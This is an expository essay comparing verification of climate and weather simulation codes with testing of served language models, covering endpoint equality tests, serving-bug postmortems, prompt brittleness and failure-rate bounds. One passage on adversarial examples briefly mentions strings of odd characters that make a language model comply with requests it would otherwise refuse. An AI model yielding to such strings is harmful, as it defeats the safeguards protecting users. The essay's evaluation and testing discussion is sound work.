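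A failure shows that two versions differ, but not which one is right. Milroy, Baker and colleagues (2018) report in *Nine time steps* that Mira failed because of an instruction called fused multiply-add, which performs a multiplication and an addition with one rounding instead of two, and that it passed with the instruction turned off. As Price-Broncucia and colleagues point out, fewer roundings should in theory make the result more accurate, so the version that failed may be the better one. A pass doesn't show that either version is right, since a new version that reproduces an old bug will pass. Confidence in the reference version comes from other sources, including the judgement of climate scientists and separate tests of the numerical methods.

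### From one year to a few hours

Milroy and colleagues shortened the runs from a year to nine time steps, or about four and a half simulated hours. This cut the computing needed for each run by a factor of roughly 70. By the ninth step, the values of most variables had spread enough to measure but were still well contained, although many modellers had thought that tiny errors spread too wildly in the first steps for a useful comparison. The short test uses 108 variables and an ensemble of 350 runs.

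The nine-step test also uses values at a single moment instead of annual averages, so it can detect local changes. For each change, Milroy and colleagues made 30 runs and tested all 4,060 possible sets of three. The one-year test failed the diffusion change in 33% of these sets, so its original pass was the more likely result but far from certain. The nine-step test detected this change much more reliably. When the researchers made bare glacier ice absorb all sunlight, which affected only 0.36% of grid cells, the nine-step test failed 96.3% of sets, compared with 12.8% for the one-year test.

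Because the short test is so sensitive, it flagged a switch from one random-number generator to another, which should not affect the climate and which the one-year test passed. It can also miss slow effects. Milroy and colleagues constructed one such case by making surfaces north of 57° reflect no sunlight. The runs begin on 1 January, when that region is almost dark, so nine steps showed hardly any difference. Such cases were hard to find, and the researchers recommend starting with the short test and using the one-year test mainly to interpret failures.

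Price-Broncucia and colleagues extended the short test to another atmospheric code, MPAS-A, using 43 variables, 26 components and 200 reference runs. To imitate a common programming mistake, they rewrote a small routine twice, once correctly and once with a count off by one. After six simulated hours, the typical difference in horizontal wind from the original was 0.12430 for the correct rewrite and 0.12436 for the faulty one, so a developer could not have told them apart from these figures. The consistency test failed 0.22% of sets from the correct version and 100% from the faulty one.

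The settings need adjusting for a larger system. A newer version of CESM has 275 usable variables and needs 130 components to capture 95% of the variation. With the old threshold of two standard deviations, the formula above gives a false-alarm rate of about 4.4%. Price-Broncucia and colleagues therefore widened the threshold to 2.24. They also increased the ensemble to 1,800 runs, because a small ensemble underestimates the variation of the minor components, which causes further false alarms. In CESM's ocean component, global averaging erased the effects of some changes, so the ocean test compares individual grid points.

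### Why identical prompts get different answers

Bit-for-bit checks also fail for most language models that companies serve over the internet. The same prompt can produce different answers even at a temperature of zero, where the model picks its top-scoring token and the answer should always be the same. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a Qwen model, given one prompt 1,000 times at this setting, produced 80 different outputs.

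The experiment comes from Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which traces the variation to rounding. The result of computer arithmetic can depend on the order of operations. For example, $(0.1+10^{20})-10^{20}$ gives 0, while $0.1+(10^{20}-10^{20})$ gives 0.1. The main cause of the variation is that servers process requests in batches, and the software divides up its sums differently for batches of different sizes. The rounding in one user's answer therefore depends on how many other people are using the server. Many engineers had blamed parallel processors finishing in an unpredictable order, but the operations whose results depend on that order are usually absent when a language model generates text.

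Rounding errors usually make no visible difference. But when two tokens have almost equal scores, a rounding error can change which one comes first, and the model then continues from different text. Thinking Machines removes this variation by adding the numbers in the same order at every batch size, which makes the model somewhat slower. The outputs are identical only while the hardware and software stay the same. Providers use varied hardware, so Karvonen and colleagues expect testers to still need statistical methods.

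### Testing which model an interface serves

A provider can alter a model without telling its users. For example, it may quantise the model, which means storing the weights with fewer digits to save memory. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a test for such changes. A tester collects answers from a trusted copy of the model and from an endpoint, the address where a provider serves it, then checks whether both sets could have come from the same distribution.

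In their main experiments, Gao and colleagues took 25 short passages from Wikipedia and collected an average of ten continuations of each from each source. The similarity $k$ of two continuations of the same passage is the number of positions at which they have the same token. With $P$ for the trusted copy and $Q$ for the endpoint, the test computes

$$D=\overline{k}_{PP}+\overline{k}_{QQ}-2\,\overline{k}_{PQ}$$

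where the bars are averages over pairs of continuations. If the sources differ, continuations from one source tend to resemble each other more than they resemble those from the other, and $D$ rises. The tester finds out how large $D$ gets by chance by repeating the comparison with both samples drawn from the trusted copy. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% across several kinds of quantisation and hidden watermarking.

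Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints for four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. They compared each endpoint with the model at two common levels of numerical precision, and flagged it only if it differed from both. Eleven endpoints failed, and no audit cost more than a dollar. Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was.

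As with CESM, a failed test does not show that the new version is worse. On programming tasks, the size of the difference measured by the test was only moderately related to the difference in accuracy ($R^2=0.39$). The result also depends on the choice of prompts. Fireworks' Llama 3.1 8B endpoint passed on the Wikipedia passages but failed on programming and chat prompts.

Random sampling makes small changes hard to see, because even an unchanged model gives varied answers. Karvonen and colleagues remove most of this variation by having the provider and the tester use the same random seed. In the sampling method they study, the seed determines a random number $g_i$ for every possible token, and the software picks the token with the largest $z_i+\tau g_i$, where $z_i$ is the token's score and $\tau$ the temperature. If the provider returns token $t$, the tester computes

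$$\delta=\max_i(z_i+\tau g_i)-(z_t+\tau g_t)$$

This is zero when the tester's copy would have chosen the same token, which happened more than 98% of the time. If a provider uses 4-bit weights, mismatches are larger and more frequent, and a tester can detect the change almost perfectly from 300 tokens.

The tester still has to decide how much mismatch to tolerate. Karvonen and colleagues suggest collecting runs from every acceptable hardware set-up and flagging only results outside the range of those runs. Climate modellers had the same idea, and now recommend building the one-year reference ensemble from equal numbers of runs from each of three compilers. A broader reference reduces false alarms but hides small changes. For one Qwen model, ordinary differences between two types of graphics chip made it hard to detect a rise in sampling temperature from 1.0 to 1.1.

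Testers without a trusted copy can compare an endpoint's outputs with its earlier ones. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports hourly checks of 189 endpoints over more than four months, which found 37 suspected changes. Of these, 34 affected models with published weights, where users might expect stability. Two providers replied that they could not share details, so it is unclear what changed or whether it mattered. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) offers a cheaper check that needs only the output. It searches for prompts where two next tokens are almost equally likely, so that a slight change in the model visibly shifts the output. CESM testers need no such search because chaos amplifies small differences.

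### Serving bugs that evaluations missed

Between August and early September 2025, three bugs degraded the answers of Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published that September, explains why the company took weeks to find them. The first bug sent some requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. It initially affected 0.8% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model, but a routine load-balancing change raised this to 16% in the worst hour. The second bug sometimes gave high probability to tokens that should have been very rare, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in some answers to English questions.

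The third had a longer history. Some steps of the calculation used 16-bit numbers and others used 32-bit numbers, so they could produce different answers about which token was most probable, and that token was sometimes dropped from consideration. Engineers added a workaround in December 2024 and removed it in August 2025, believing they had fixed the cause. The workaround had been hiding a second fault, in a fast approximate search for the most probable tokens, which returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes. This fault appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated operations, and even on whether debugging tools were running.

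Anthropic had been checking changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks and trial releases to small groups. It says these missed the problems users reported, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. It also admits relying too heavily on noisy evaluations.

A score can easily miss such bugs. Suppose a model normally passes 70% of a suite of 500 tasks, each run once, so that its score has a standard error of about two percentage points. A bug that completely ruins 0.8% of the answers lowers the expected score by about 0.6 points. A bug that affects 16% of answers, but lowers their pass rate only from 70% to 60%, lowers the score by 1.6 points. Both drops are smaller than the standard error, so neither would stand out. And if the suite's requests reach the model by a different route from ordinary traffic, the test might miss a fault in how ordinary traffic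 is routed.

The same-seed test looks better suited to detecting faults in how tokens are chosen, because it checks every token instead of a single score at the end of a task. Karvonen and colleagues showed that it detects sampling errors and simulated bugs. It would still have to run on live traffic to catch a routing error. Anthropic's remedies included evaluations that better distinguish working versions from broken ones, and continuous evaluation of the systems that serve its users.

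### Rare behaviour and intended updates

The one-year test missed the diffusion change, and a test of an AI system could miss a more worrying one. An update could leave typical answers unchanged while making a rare harmful answer more common. If the harmful answer's rate rose from one in 100,000 to one in 1,000, a sample of 250 answers would still have a 78% chance of containing no example. An equality test could catch the update only if the update also changed common answers.

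Gao and colleagues gave a Llama model a small amount of further training on programming data and then tested it on Wikipedia passages. Even after one pass through the data, their test detected the change more than half the time. This sensitivity helps a tester looking for undisclosed changes. It is a problem for a developer who wants to improve one behaviour and confirm that the others have stayed the same, because a strict equality test will probably fail the new version whether or not anything has gone wrong.

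CESM's developers face this problem whenever they improve the science in their code. Several times a year, they deliberately change the simulated climate and build a new reference ensemble from the new version. They cannot use the consistency test to evaluate that change, because the old reference no longer applies. They have to decide on other grounds, such as comparisons with observations, whether the new version is acceptable.

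AI developers also replace their reference each time they release a new model, but they have weaker evidence for accepting the new one. They can compare something coarser than the full text, such as the pass rate on tasks that the change should not affect. Gao and colleagues note that such a comparison can miss real differences, because two models with the same accuracy can give different answers. Equality tests therefore transfer best to changes that should have no effect, such as new hardware or faster serving software.

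### When small perturbations do not grow

The CESM test also depends on rapid error growth. If perturbations of $10^{-14}$ stayed tiny, the reference runs would be almost identical and nearly any change would fail the test. Testing language models does not require such growth, because a new random seed is enough to produce a different answer. The dependence on error growth is more of a problem for neural networks that forecast the weather.

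In 2023, Selz and Craig reported that Pangu-Weather lacked the butterfly effect, the fast growth of tiny errors that physical codes show. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, found the same in other models. In a physical code, the smallest perturbations grow by orders of magnitude within a day or two, so their initial size soon hardly matters. In the learned models, perturbations of every size grow at a similar, slower rate, and those that start far smaller tend to stay far smaller. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) reports a similar weakness in four recent models that produce probabilistic forecasts. Errors spread to larger scales correctly, but the models reproduced the fast early growth poorly.

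Hassanzadeh and colleagues attribute this to training data that leave out small, fast processes. They tested the idea on a simple chaotic system with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Networks trained on only the slow variables, at widely spaced times, forecast well but lacked the fast error growth. Networks trained on all the variables at every time step reproduced that growth closely, but their forecast errors were about seven times larger. Pangu-Weather consists of four networks that step forward by 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours. The 24-hour network gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days and showed only slow error growth. The 1-hour network showed rapid error growth, but its forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days and it produced too much variation at the smallest scales.

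Applying the CESM recipe to the 24-hour network would produce a reference ensemble that is far too narrow. In single precision the runs might all be identical, because rounding erases perturbations of $10^{-14}$. Price-Broncucia and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried to test a single-precision version of MPAS-A. The perturbations for a learned model would have to be about as large as the differences in output its developers are willing to accept, such as those caused by switching to another type of chip.

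A simpler test might also work for a learned model that amplifies small errors slowly. Before the CESM method existed, climate modellers checked a new machine by seeing whether its rounding errors grew faster than a small temperature perturbation did over the first few days. That test stopped working when a new version of CESM's atmosphere code began to amplify small errors within a few steps. An engineer could perhaps return to it for such a learned model, comparing two versions directly and setting a tolerance for the difference.

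## Sampling a parameter space and predicting between the runs

A consistency test compares two versions of a code at the same settings. To learn what a code does at other settings, a scientist has to run it at those settings or predict the result from other runs. Scientists can't run a large code at every setting. With 31 uncertain parameters, trying every combination of one high and one low value for each would take $2^{31}$ runs, about 2.1 billion. Climate scientists can usually do a few hundred runs at most, according to *A Self-Diagnosing Structural Error-Aware Parameter Estimation Method for Earth System Models* (2026).

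### Choosing the runs

The figure of 31 comes from *Optimizing Objective Model Calibration Approaches using Single Column Models* (2026), which uses CESM's atmosphere code to simulate a single vertical column of air instead of the whole globe, so each run needs much less computation. Eleven of the parameters concern convection, eleven the formation of cloud droplets, ice and rain, and nine airborne particles. Experts set a plausible range for each parameter. Every run has its own combination of values, and the set of runs is called a perturbed-parameter ensemble. Modellers who tune a code by hand usually change only a few parameters at a time, so they see much less of the range of results the code can produce.

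The study picks its combinations with a Latin hypercube design. For $n$ runs, the design divides each parameter's range into $n$ equal intervals and uses each interval exactly once. With two parameters and four runs, this is like placing four rooks on a four-by-four chessboard so that no rook attacks another. This is an advantage when only a few parameters matter, which is common. If one parameter out of 31 drives the result, a Latin hypercube of 300 runs includes 300 different values of it, whereas the grid of high and low values includes only two, however many runs it uses.

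The rule controls each parameter separately and does not guarantee a good spread of combinations. Four rooks along the diagonal satisfy it and leave most of the board empty. Designers therefore often generate many Latin hypercubes and keep the one whose closest pair of runs is farthest apart. Even the best design leaves a 31-dimensional space almost entirely unsampled, because 300 runs can cover at most 300 of the 2.1 billion combinations of high and low parameter values.

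### Filling the gaps with an emulator

To predict the output at settings they have not run, scientists fit an emulator, a cheap statistical model of the code. A common choice is a Gaussian process, which treats the unknown output as a random function with a prior mean $m(x)$ and a covariance $k(x,x')$ between the outputs at any two settings. After runs at settings $X$ with outputs $y$, the prediction at a new setting $x$ and its variance are

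$$\hat f(x)=m(x)+k(x,X)\,K^{-1}\,(y-m(X))$$

$$v(x)=k(x,x)-k(x,X)\,K^{-1}\,k(X,x)$$

where $K=k(X,X)+\sigma^2 I$, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of any noise in the output. The prediction starts from the prior guess and corrects it by a weighted sum of the amounts by which the runs differed from that guess. Runs whose outputs correlate strongly with the output at $x$ get more weight.

The smoothness assumption enters through $k$. A popular form is the squared-exponential kernel, shown here with a prior variance of 1:

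$$k(x,x')=\exp\left(-\frac{(x-x')^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$$

The length-scale $\ell$ sets how far apart two settings can be before their outputs have little to do with each other. Suppose a code has one parameter and no noise, and a scientist has run it at 0 and 1. At the midpoint the formula for the variance reduces to

$$v(0.5)=1-\frac{2e^{-1/(4\ell^2)}}{1+e^{-1/(2\ell^2)}}$$

| Length-scale | Correlation between the midpoint and each run | Standard deviation at the midpoint |
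|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| 0.2 | 0.04 | 1.00 |

Before any runs, the standard deviation at the midpoint was 1. Two runs remove most of that uncertainty if the length-scale is 1, but almost none if it is 0.2. Runs reduce the uncertainty between them only if they are closer together than the distance over which the behaviour varies. With a length-scale of 0.2, matching the precision that two runs gave with a length-scale of 1 would take six runs, spaced 0.2 apart. If 31 parameters all behaved this way, it would take $6^{31}$ runs, or about $10^{24}$.

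Emulators trained on a few hundred runs work because most parameters hardly affect a given output. The statistician gives each parameter its own length-scale, which is very long for unimportant parameters. *A simple emulator that enables interpretation of parameter-output relationships* (2024) takes a related approach to sparse climate ensembles, searching step by step for the parameters and groups of parameters that matter.

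The formula for $v(x)$ does not contain the outputs $y$, so they affect the error bar only through the kernel's settings, which the statistician usually estimates from the same runs. A bad estimate can make the error bar too narrow. Suppose the true output is $\sin(20\pi x)$ and the runs are at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. All eleven outputs are zero, so the emulator will predict zero everywhere with a very narrow error bar, although the true output swings between −1 and 1 in every gap. A few extra runs at randomly chosen values of $x$ would expose this mistake, and careful users hold some runs back for that purpose. But the extra runs are also a sample, and can easily miss a fault confined to a small region.

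### Finding out which parameters matter

An emulator also makes sensitivity analysis affordable, because the analysis can need many thousands of evaluations. The variance-based version lets the parameters $X_1, X_2,\ldots$ vary independently over their ranges and divides the variance of the output $Y$ among them. Each parameter gets two indices:

$$S_i=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\mathrm{E}[Y\mid X_i])}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)},\qquad T_i=\frac{\mathrm{E}[\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid X_{-i})]}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

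where $X_{-i}$ stands for all the parameters except $X_i$. The first-order index $S_i$ is the share of the variance that the parameter explains alone. The total-effect index $T_i$ also counts its interactions with other parameters.

$S_1$ and $T_1$ can differ completely. Let $Y=X_1X_2$, where each parameter is independently 1 or −1 with equal probability. Knowing $X_1$ alone does not help to predict $Y$, so $S_1=0$. But once $X_2$ is fixed, $X_1$ determines $Y$ entirely, so $T_1=1$. A table of correlations between parameters and outputs, which climate modellers often draw as a heat map, would show zero for both parameters. *A simple emulator that enables interpretation of parameter-output relationships* criticises such maps because they ignore interactions.

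### Where simulation output is rough

A Gaussian process with one length-scale is poorly suited to functions that jump. When air flows over a wing at nearly the speed of sound, a shock wave forms on the wing and shifts as the aircraft speeds up, so the pressure at a fixed point jumps when the shock passes. A long length-scale makes the emulator smear the jump and overshoot on either side, while a short one makes it needlessly uncertain away from the jump. Engineers can instead emulate something that changes gradually, such as the position of the shock, or divide the parameter space into regions and fit a separate emulator in each.

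They can also add runs near the jump. With one parameter, each run at the midpoint of the interval that contains the jump halves that interval, so ten runs narrow it about a thousandfold. With many parameters, the jump lies along a surface, which takes far more runs to trace.

Tipping points are harder to predict, because the existing runs may show no sign of them. An ice sheet whose bed slopes downwards inland may retreat slowly until it passes a threshold, after which the retreat causes further retreat. If no run crosses the threshold, an emulator will extend the slow retreat past it. Some ocean models also have two stable circulations at the same parameter values, and the starting conditions determine which one a run settles into, so the output doesn't depend on the parameters alone. Modellers look for this by raising a parameter slowly, lowering it again, and checking whether the model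 returns by the same path. No finite set of runs can rule out a tipping point between them without some assumption about how fast the output can change.

Chaos causes another kind of roughness. A tiny change in a parameter puts a chaotic run on a different path, just as a tiny change in the starting temperature does, so an average over one simulated year varies irregularly as the parameter changes. Modellers treat this variation as noise and lengthen the runs, average over several starting conditions, or account for it in the emulator's $\sigma^2$.

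It is less clear that the scatter always hides a smooth curve. A standard counterexample is the logistic map, which repeatedly replaces $x$ with $rx(1-x)$. The sequence is chaotic for many values of $r$ between about 3.57 and 4, but between any two such values lies another at which it settles into a repeating cycle, and the long-run average changes erratically as $r$ varies. Mathematicians have proved that averages vary smoothly for certain idealised chaotic systems, but nobody has proved it for a climate model. Modellers rely instead on experience and on the argument that systems with many interacting parts tend to smooth out such irregularities.

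Ordinary software can be at least as rough. *Rethinking Performance Analysis for Configurable Software Systems* (2024) studied how programs' performance depends on their options, and counted the settings that no change to a single option would improve. Their share was comparable to that in a mathematical model where neighbouring settings have unrelated performance, about 4.4%. Many software options are either on or off, so there are no intermediate settings where performance could change gradually. Language model prompts are also made of discrete pieces.

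### What "near" means for text

Friction values of 10.1 and 10.2 in a glacier model are clearly close, but the distance between two prompts is harder to define. Counting changed letters is inadequate, because adding "not" changes only three letters and can reverse a request. A popular alternative is to compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network computes from texts so that similar texts get similar lists.

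Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, had a language model rewrite 12,000 instructions in five ways and measured how far each rewrite moved the embedding. Typos and irregular spacing moved it by about 0.36 on average. Hedges such as "roughly", together with conditional clauses, moved it by only about 0.07. Most people would treat a misspelt request as the same request and a hedged one as slightly different, so in this case embedding distance is nearly the reverse of distance in meaning.

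Human judgement of meaning is not a reliable standard either. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (Kostić, Fallon and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models on reworded questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Replacing words with synonyms lowered accuracy by an average of 7.72 percentage points, compared with 1.64 for changing sentence structure. But in a question about the psychologist Abraham Maslow, the synonym version changed the correct answer from "Hierarchy of needs" to "Ladder of necessities". Only the original is the name of his theory, so part of the 7.72-point drop may reflect questions that the rewording made worse.

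A tester can also choose a distance and measure how quickly scores change with it. Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, did this with a tool from geology, the semivariogram:

$$\gamma(d)=\tfrac12\,\mathrm{E}\left[(A(p)-A(p'))^2\right]$$

Here $A(p)$ is a model's accuracy on a whole task when it runs with prompt $p$, and the average is over pairs of prompts at embedding distance $d$. The curve rises with distance and levels off where the two accuracies are no longer correlated. That distance serves as a length-scale. Zhu and colleagues found that the curve levelled off at a short distance on two tasks, writing financial formulas and operating everyday apps. On a third, labelling terms in financial text, accuracy stayed correlated over about four times that distance. So prompts can have a measurable length-scale, but it depends on the task. All the prompts came from attempts to improve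 a prompt for one model, DeepSeek-V3.1, so the result may not hold for the more varied prompts that users write.

Another approach ignores the text and counts two questions as near if other models tend to get both right or both wrong. *ProEval* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) estimates the covariance $k$ from earlier models' scores on the same questions, then applies the Gaussian-process formulas above to a new model. It uses the emulator to choose which questions to ask next, and estimates the average score to within one percentage point with 8 to 65 times fewer questions than competing methods. If earlier scores are unavailable, it uses embeddings instead.

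This is a working emulator for an AI evaluation, and its smoothness assumption is that the new model resembles the earlier ones. Huang and colleagues group models by their pattern of scores, and the program gives no estimate if the new model's group has fewer than three members. They also prove a bound on the error, but it is informative only when the number of earlier models grows faster than the number of questions, and few testers outside a large developer have that many models.

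### Rewording the same question

The most direct test of smoothness is to change a question slightly and check whether the answer changes. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *Brittlebench* on two commercial models and six with published weights, using eight public benchmarks. They introduced typos and spacing errors, padded the prompt with extra characters at both ends, added context such as a persona, or had a language model paraphrase the question. A second language model checked 2,400 examples of the riskiest alterations and found that only five had lost information needed for the answer.

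The table gives the average loss of accuracy, in percentage points, across six multiple-choice benchmarks. Each figure is for the most damaging alteration in its group, so a typical alteration lowered accuracy less.

| Model | Typos and spacing | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
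| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Those drops are not surprising, because each word had a 50% chance of containing a typo. More surprisingly, adding five quotation marks at each end of the prompt cut Qwen3 8B's accuracy from 78.5% to 62.0%, while adding five spaces at each end left it at 78.5%. Both changes add the same number of characters and equally little meaning, so a tester could not have predicted the difference from either measure of distance. But when Romanou and colleagues increased the number of typos step by step, accuracy mostly fell steadily, so a tester could interpolate between the typo levels they tried.

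A single alteration also changed the ranking of the six models with published weights in 63% of cases. Pairs of alterations usually did more harm than single ones, and their effect depended on the order in which the researchers applied them. Both commercial models date from 2025, and stronger ones have since replaced them.

To separate hard questions from sensitivity to wording, Romanou and colleagues divide the variance of the results in two. Let $Y$ be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, $D$ the question and $P$ the alteration. Then

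$$\mathrm{Var}(Y)=\mathrm{Var}_D(\mathrm{E}_P[Y\mid D])+\mathrm{E}_D[\mathrm{Var}_P(Y\mid D)]$$

Their "brittleness" score is the second term divided by $\mathrm{Var}(Y)$, a quantity simulation scientists would recognise. If the question and the alteration are the two parameters of a code, the score is the alteration's total-effect index $T_P$, and the first term divided by $\mathrm{Var}(Y)$ is the question's first-order index $S_D$. By the equation, the two indices add up to 1.

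Because the brittleness score matches a total-effect index, it includes interactions between wording and question. Suppose a model answers half the questions correctly under one wording and the other half under another. Both wordings score 50%, so wording has no effect on the average, yet the brittleness score is 100%. The score is also a share of the total variance, so it can be high even when errors are rare. A model that errs on 1% of answers, scattered at random over questions and wordings, would have a brittleness score close to 100%. The published scores are about one half for most of the models with published weights and more than a quarter for the commercial ones.

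Romanou and colleagues ran each altered question only once, so the score mixes sensitivity to wording with randomness in the model's sampling. A model unaffected by wording that answered every question correctly 70% of the time would have a within-question variance of $0.7\times0.3=0.21$, and the calculation would count all of it as sensitivity to wording. They set Claude Opus 4.5's temperature to zero to reduce this problem, though rounding on a busy server can still change an answer at that setting. They therefore describe the wording component as an upper bound. If testers repeated each altered question, they could estimate a third term, $\mathrm{E}_{D,P}[\mathrm{Var}_R(Y\mid D,P)]$, where $R$ is the run, and subtract the sampling noise.

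### Slopes inside the network

A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, is a continuous function of the numbers that represent its input. In *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026), Liu and Chu use this to bound the effect of rewording. Let $h_0$ and $h_1$ be a network's internal states at some layer for two prompts with the same meaning, and $\pi(y\mid h)$ the probability it gives to the next token $y$. A first-order Taylor expansion approximates the change in $\log\pi$ by the slope times the difference between the states, and the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality then gives

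$$|\Delta\log\pi(y\mid h)|\lesssim\|\nabla_h\log\pi(y\mid h_0)\|\cdot\|h_1-h_0\|$$

They computed the right-hand side for 11 models, using 12 prompt templates and 500 examples from each dataset. In an image classifier they examined, pictures of the same class moved closer together over most of its layers, but in the language models equivalent prompts moved apart. In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance between them grew from almost zero to about 70 across the layers. The slope shrank, but not enough to keep the bound low. Within each family of models, those with a higher bound also tended to score higher on an existing measure of prompt sensitivity.

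None of the 11 models had more than 4 billion weights, so the finding may not hold for much larger commercial models. A large upper bound also does not prove a large effect, because the inequality allows for the worst case, where the difference between the states points exactly along the slope. In a space of 3,000 dimensions, two vectors with random directions typically have an inner product of only about 2% of the product of their lengths. The Taylor expansion is accurate only for small differences, and a distance of 70 may not be small. Liu and Chu acknowledge that the linear approximation may introduce errors. They have more direct evidence from an experiment. Forcing the two states to be equal at a chosen layer reduced the sensitivity, although one would expect the outputs to converge after that change.

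In a chaotic simulation, the derivative of a long run's average with respect to a parameter generally grows exponentially with the length of the run, even when the average itself changes only gradually with the parameter. A bound based on that derivative would be too large to be useful.

The worst case does matter when someone is looking for it. In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues reported that image classifiers could be made to fail by changes too small for a person to see, now called adversarial examples. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy explained in 2014 why many small changes can have a large joint effect. Suppose a score depends on $n$ pixel values with weights $w_i$. Moving each value by $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the score changes it by

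$$\epsilon\sum_{i=1}^{n}|w_i|$$

If the weights are all of similar size, random changes of the same magnitude mostly cancel, and their total effect is smaller than that of the deliberate change by a factor of about $\sqrt{n}$. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so the deliberate change is nearly 400 times as effective. A tester who tries random changes around an image would wrongly conclude that the classifier is smooth there, because they would miss the much larger effect that an attacker can produce by following the slope.

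Language models have the same weakness. Researchers have found strings of odd characters that make a model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts also searches for harmful perturbations on purpose, computing those that would grow fastest over the first two days and including them in its ensemble. However, some users deliberately choose prompts to defeat a model's safeguards, and weather forecasters face no such opponent.

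### Repeated tries and close variants

Newer models make far fewer mistakes on simple questions, so it is possible to see how the remaining mistakes cluster. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 136 families of questions. Each family has an original and three variants that require the same skill but change the names, clause order or pictures. The tasks include counting objects in an image and reversing a string of letters. At least three of four people had solved each original. The researchers ran each of 18 models six times on every question and used those runs to estimate how often a model would succeed on all 16 tries if it attempted each question in a family four times.

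The five best models answered 96% to 98% of single tries correctly. They answered an average of 85.8% of questions correctly on all 16 tries, with GPT-6.2 Astra the highest at 92.4%. The questions are not typical, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original only if at least one of five models got it wrong, and a variant only if at least one of seven did. The single-try scores are also higher than those of individuals working without tools, who got 90.8% of the originals right.

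If errors were independent across tries, a model with 97% accuracy would pass all 16 tries in $0.97^{16}\approx61\%$ of families. The actual figure is 85.8%, so failures cluster, and a success on one try is evidence about nearby tries. Nearly all of this clustering is within single questions. If a model's results on the four questions were independent of each other, its family score would be its chance of answering one question correctly on all four tries, raised to the fourth power. For the five best models, this averages about 83%. Repeated failures on the same question therefore account for about 22 of the 24 points between 61% and 85.8%, and failures shared between variants account for only two or three.

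Kelly and colleagues also report the correlation between questions in the same family, which was 0.09 to 0.20 for the 12 best models. In the squared-exponential formula, that puts two variants about two length-scales apart. An emulator given a model's results on three questions in a family could narrow its error bar for the fourth by only 1% to 4%. The estimate is rough because the selection of hard questions may have altered the correlation and models that rarely fail provide little data on failure. But these variants are as close to each other as a careful author could make them, and a model's results on some of them still do little to predict its result on another.

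Other models' results were a better guide. In one family of four spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, which accounted for 78 of the family's 89 failed tries. The four questions looked equally easy to the people who checked them. Huang and colleagues use this kind of pattern when they infer how near questions are to each other from other models' scores instead of from the text.

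### Averages and single answers

A defender of the emulator could reply that testers rarely need to predict a single answer. Climate modellers emulate averages, which vary more smoothly than the weather on a given afternoon, and an AI tester could likewise emulate average scores over many tasks.

The mathematics supports this up to a point. When an emulator predicts the average over $M$ questions, the variance of its prediction is

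$$\frac{1}{M^2}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}v(x_i,x_j)$$

where $v(x_i,x_j)$ is the covariance that remains between its errors on questions $i$ and $j$. If the errors are unrelated, only the $M$ terms with $i=j$ survive, and the variance shrinks as $1/M$. Much of the effect of wording does seem to be unrelated across questions. In *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), Sadrieh examined four models and found that the interaction between a phrasing and the particular example accounted for 54% of the variability per example on average. A single phrasing was rarely the best or the worst for every example.

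Wording effects that shift every question in the same direction do not cancel in the average. If a model scores 80%, the variance of its results is $0.8\times0.2=0.16$. If wording accounted for a quarter of this, or 0.04, and its effects on different questions were independent, rewording a test of 1,000 questions would typically move the average by $0.2/\sqrt{1000}$, or about 0.6 percentage points. The typos and spacing errors in Romanou and colleagues' tests moved averages by 6 to 9 points. The semivariograms of Zhu and colleagues also describe averages over whole tasks, and these were rough on two of the three tasks.

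So the reply holds for some averages, and a tester can check which ones by varying the prompts and estimating a length-scale before trusting any interpolation. It doesn't help when the concern is one rare answer. Glaciologists want the total mass of ice lost by 2050, and errors at different points on the ice sheet can offset each other in that total. But a model's correct answers to other users don't offset dangerous instructions it gives to one. A tester can still bound how often such answers occur by drawing tasks at random, which doesn't require smoothness, but the bound doesn't identify the prompts that cause them.

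## What a finite number of runs can certify

After a set of runs, a tester may want to make one of two claims. The weaker claim is that the failure rate over a stated distribution of settings is below some figure $p$, which a modest number of runs can support for any system. The stronger claim is that no setting in the parameter space fails. Unless the space is small enough to run completely, that claim needs an assumption about the untested settings.

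### Bounding a failure rate

Suppose a tester draws $n$ settings at random from the stated distribution, runs the system once at each, and sees no failures. If the true failure rate were $p$, the chance of such a clean sample would be $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

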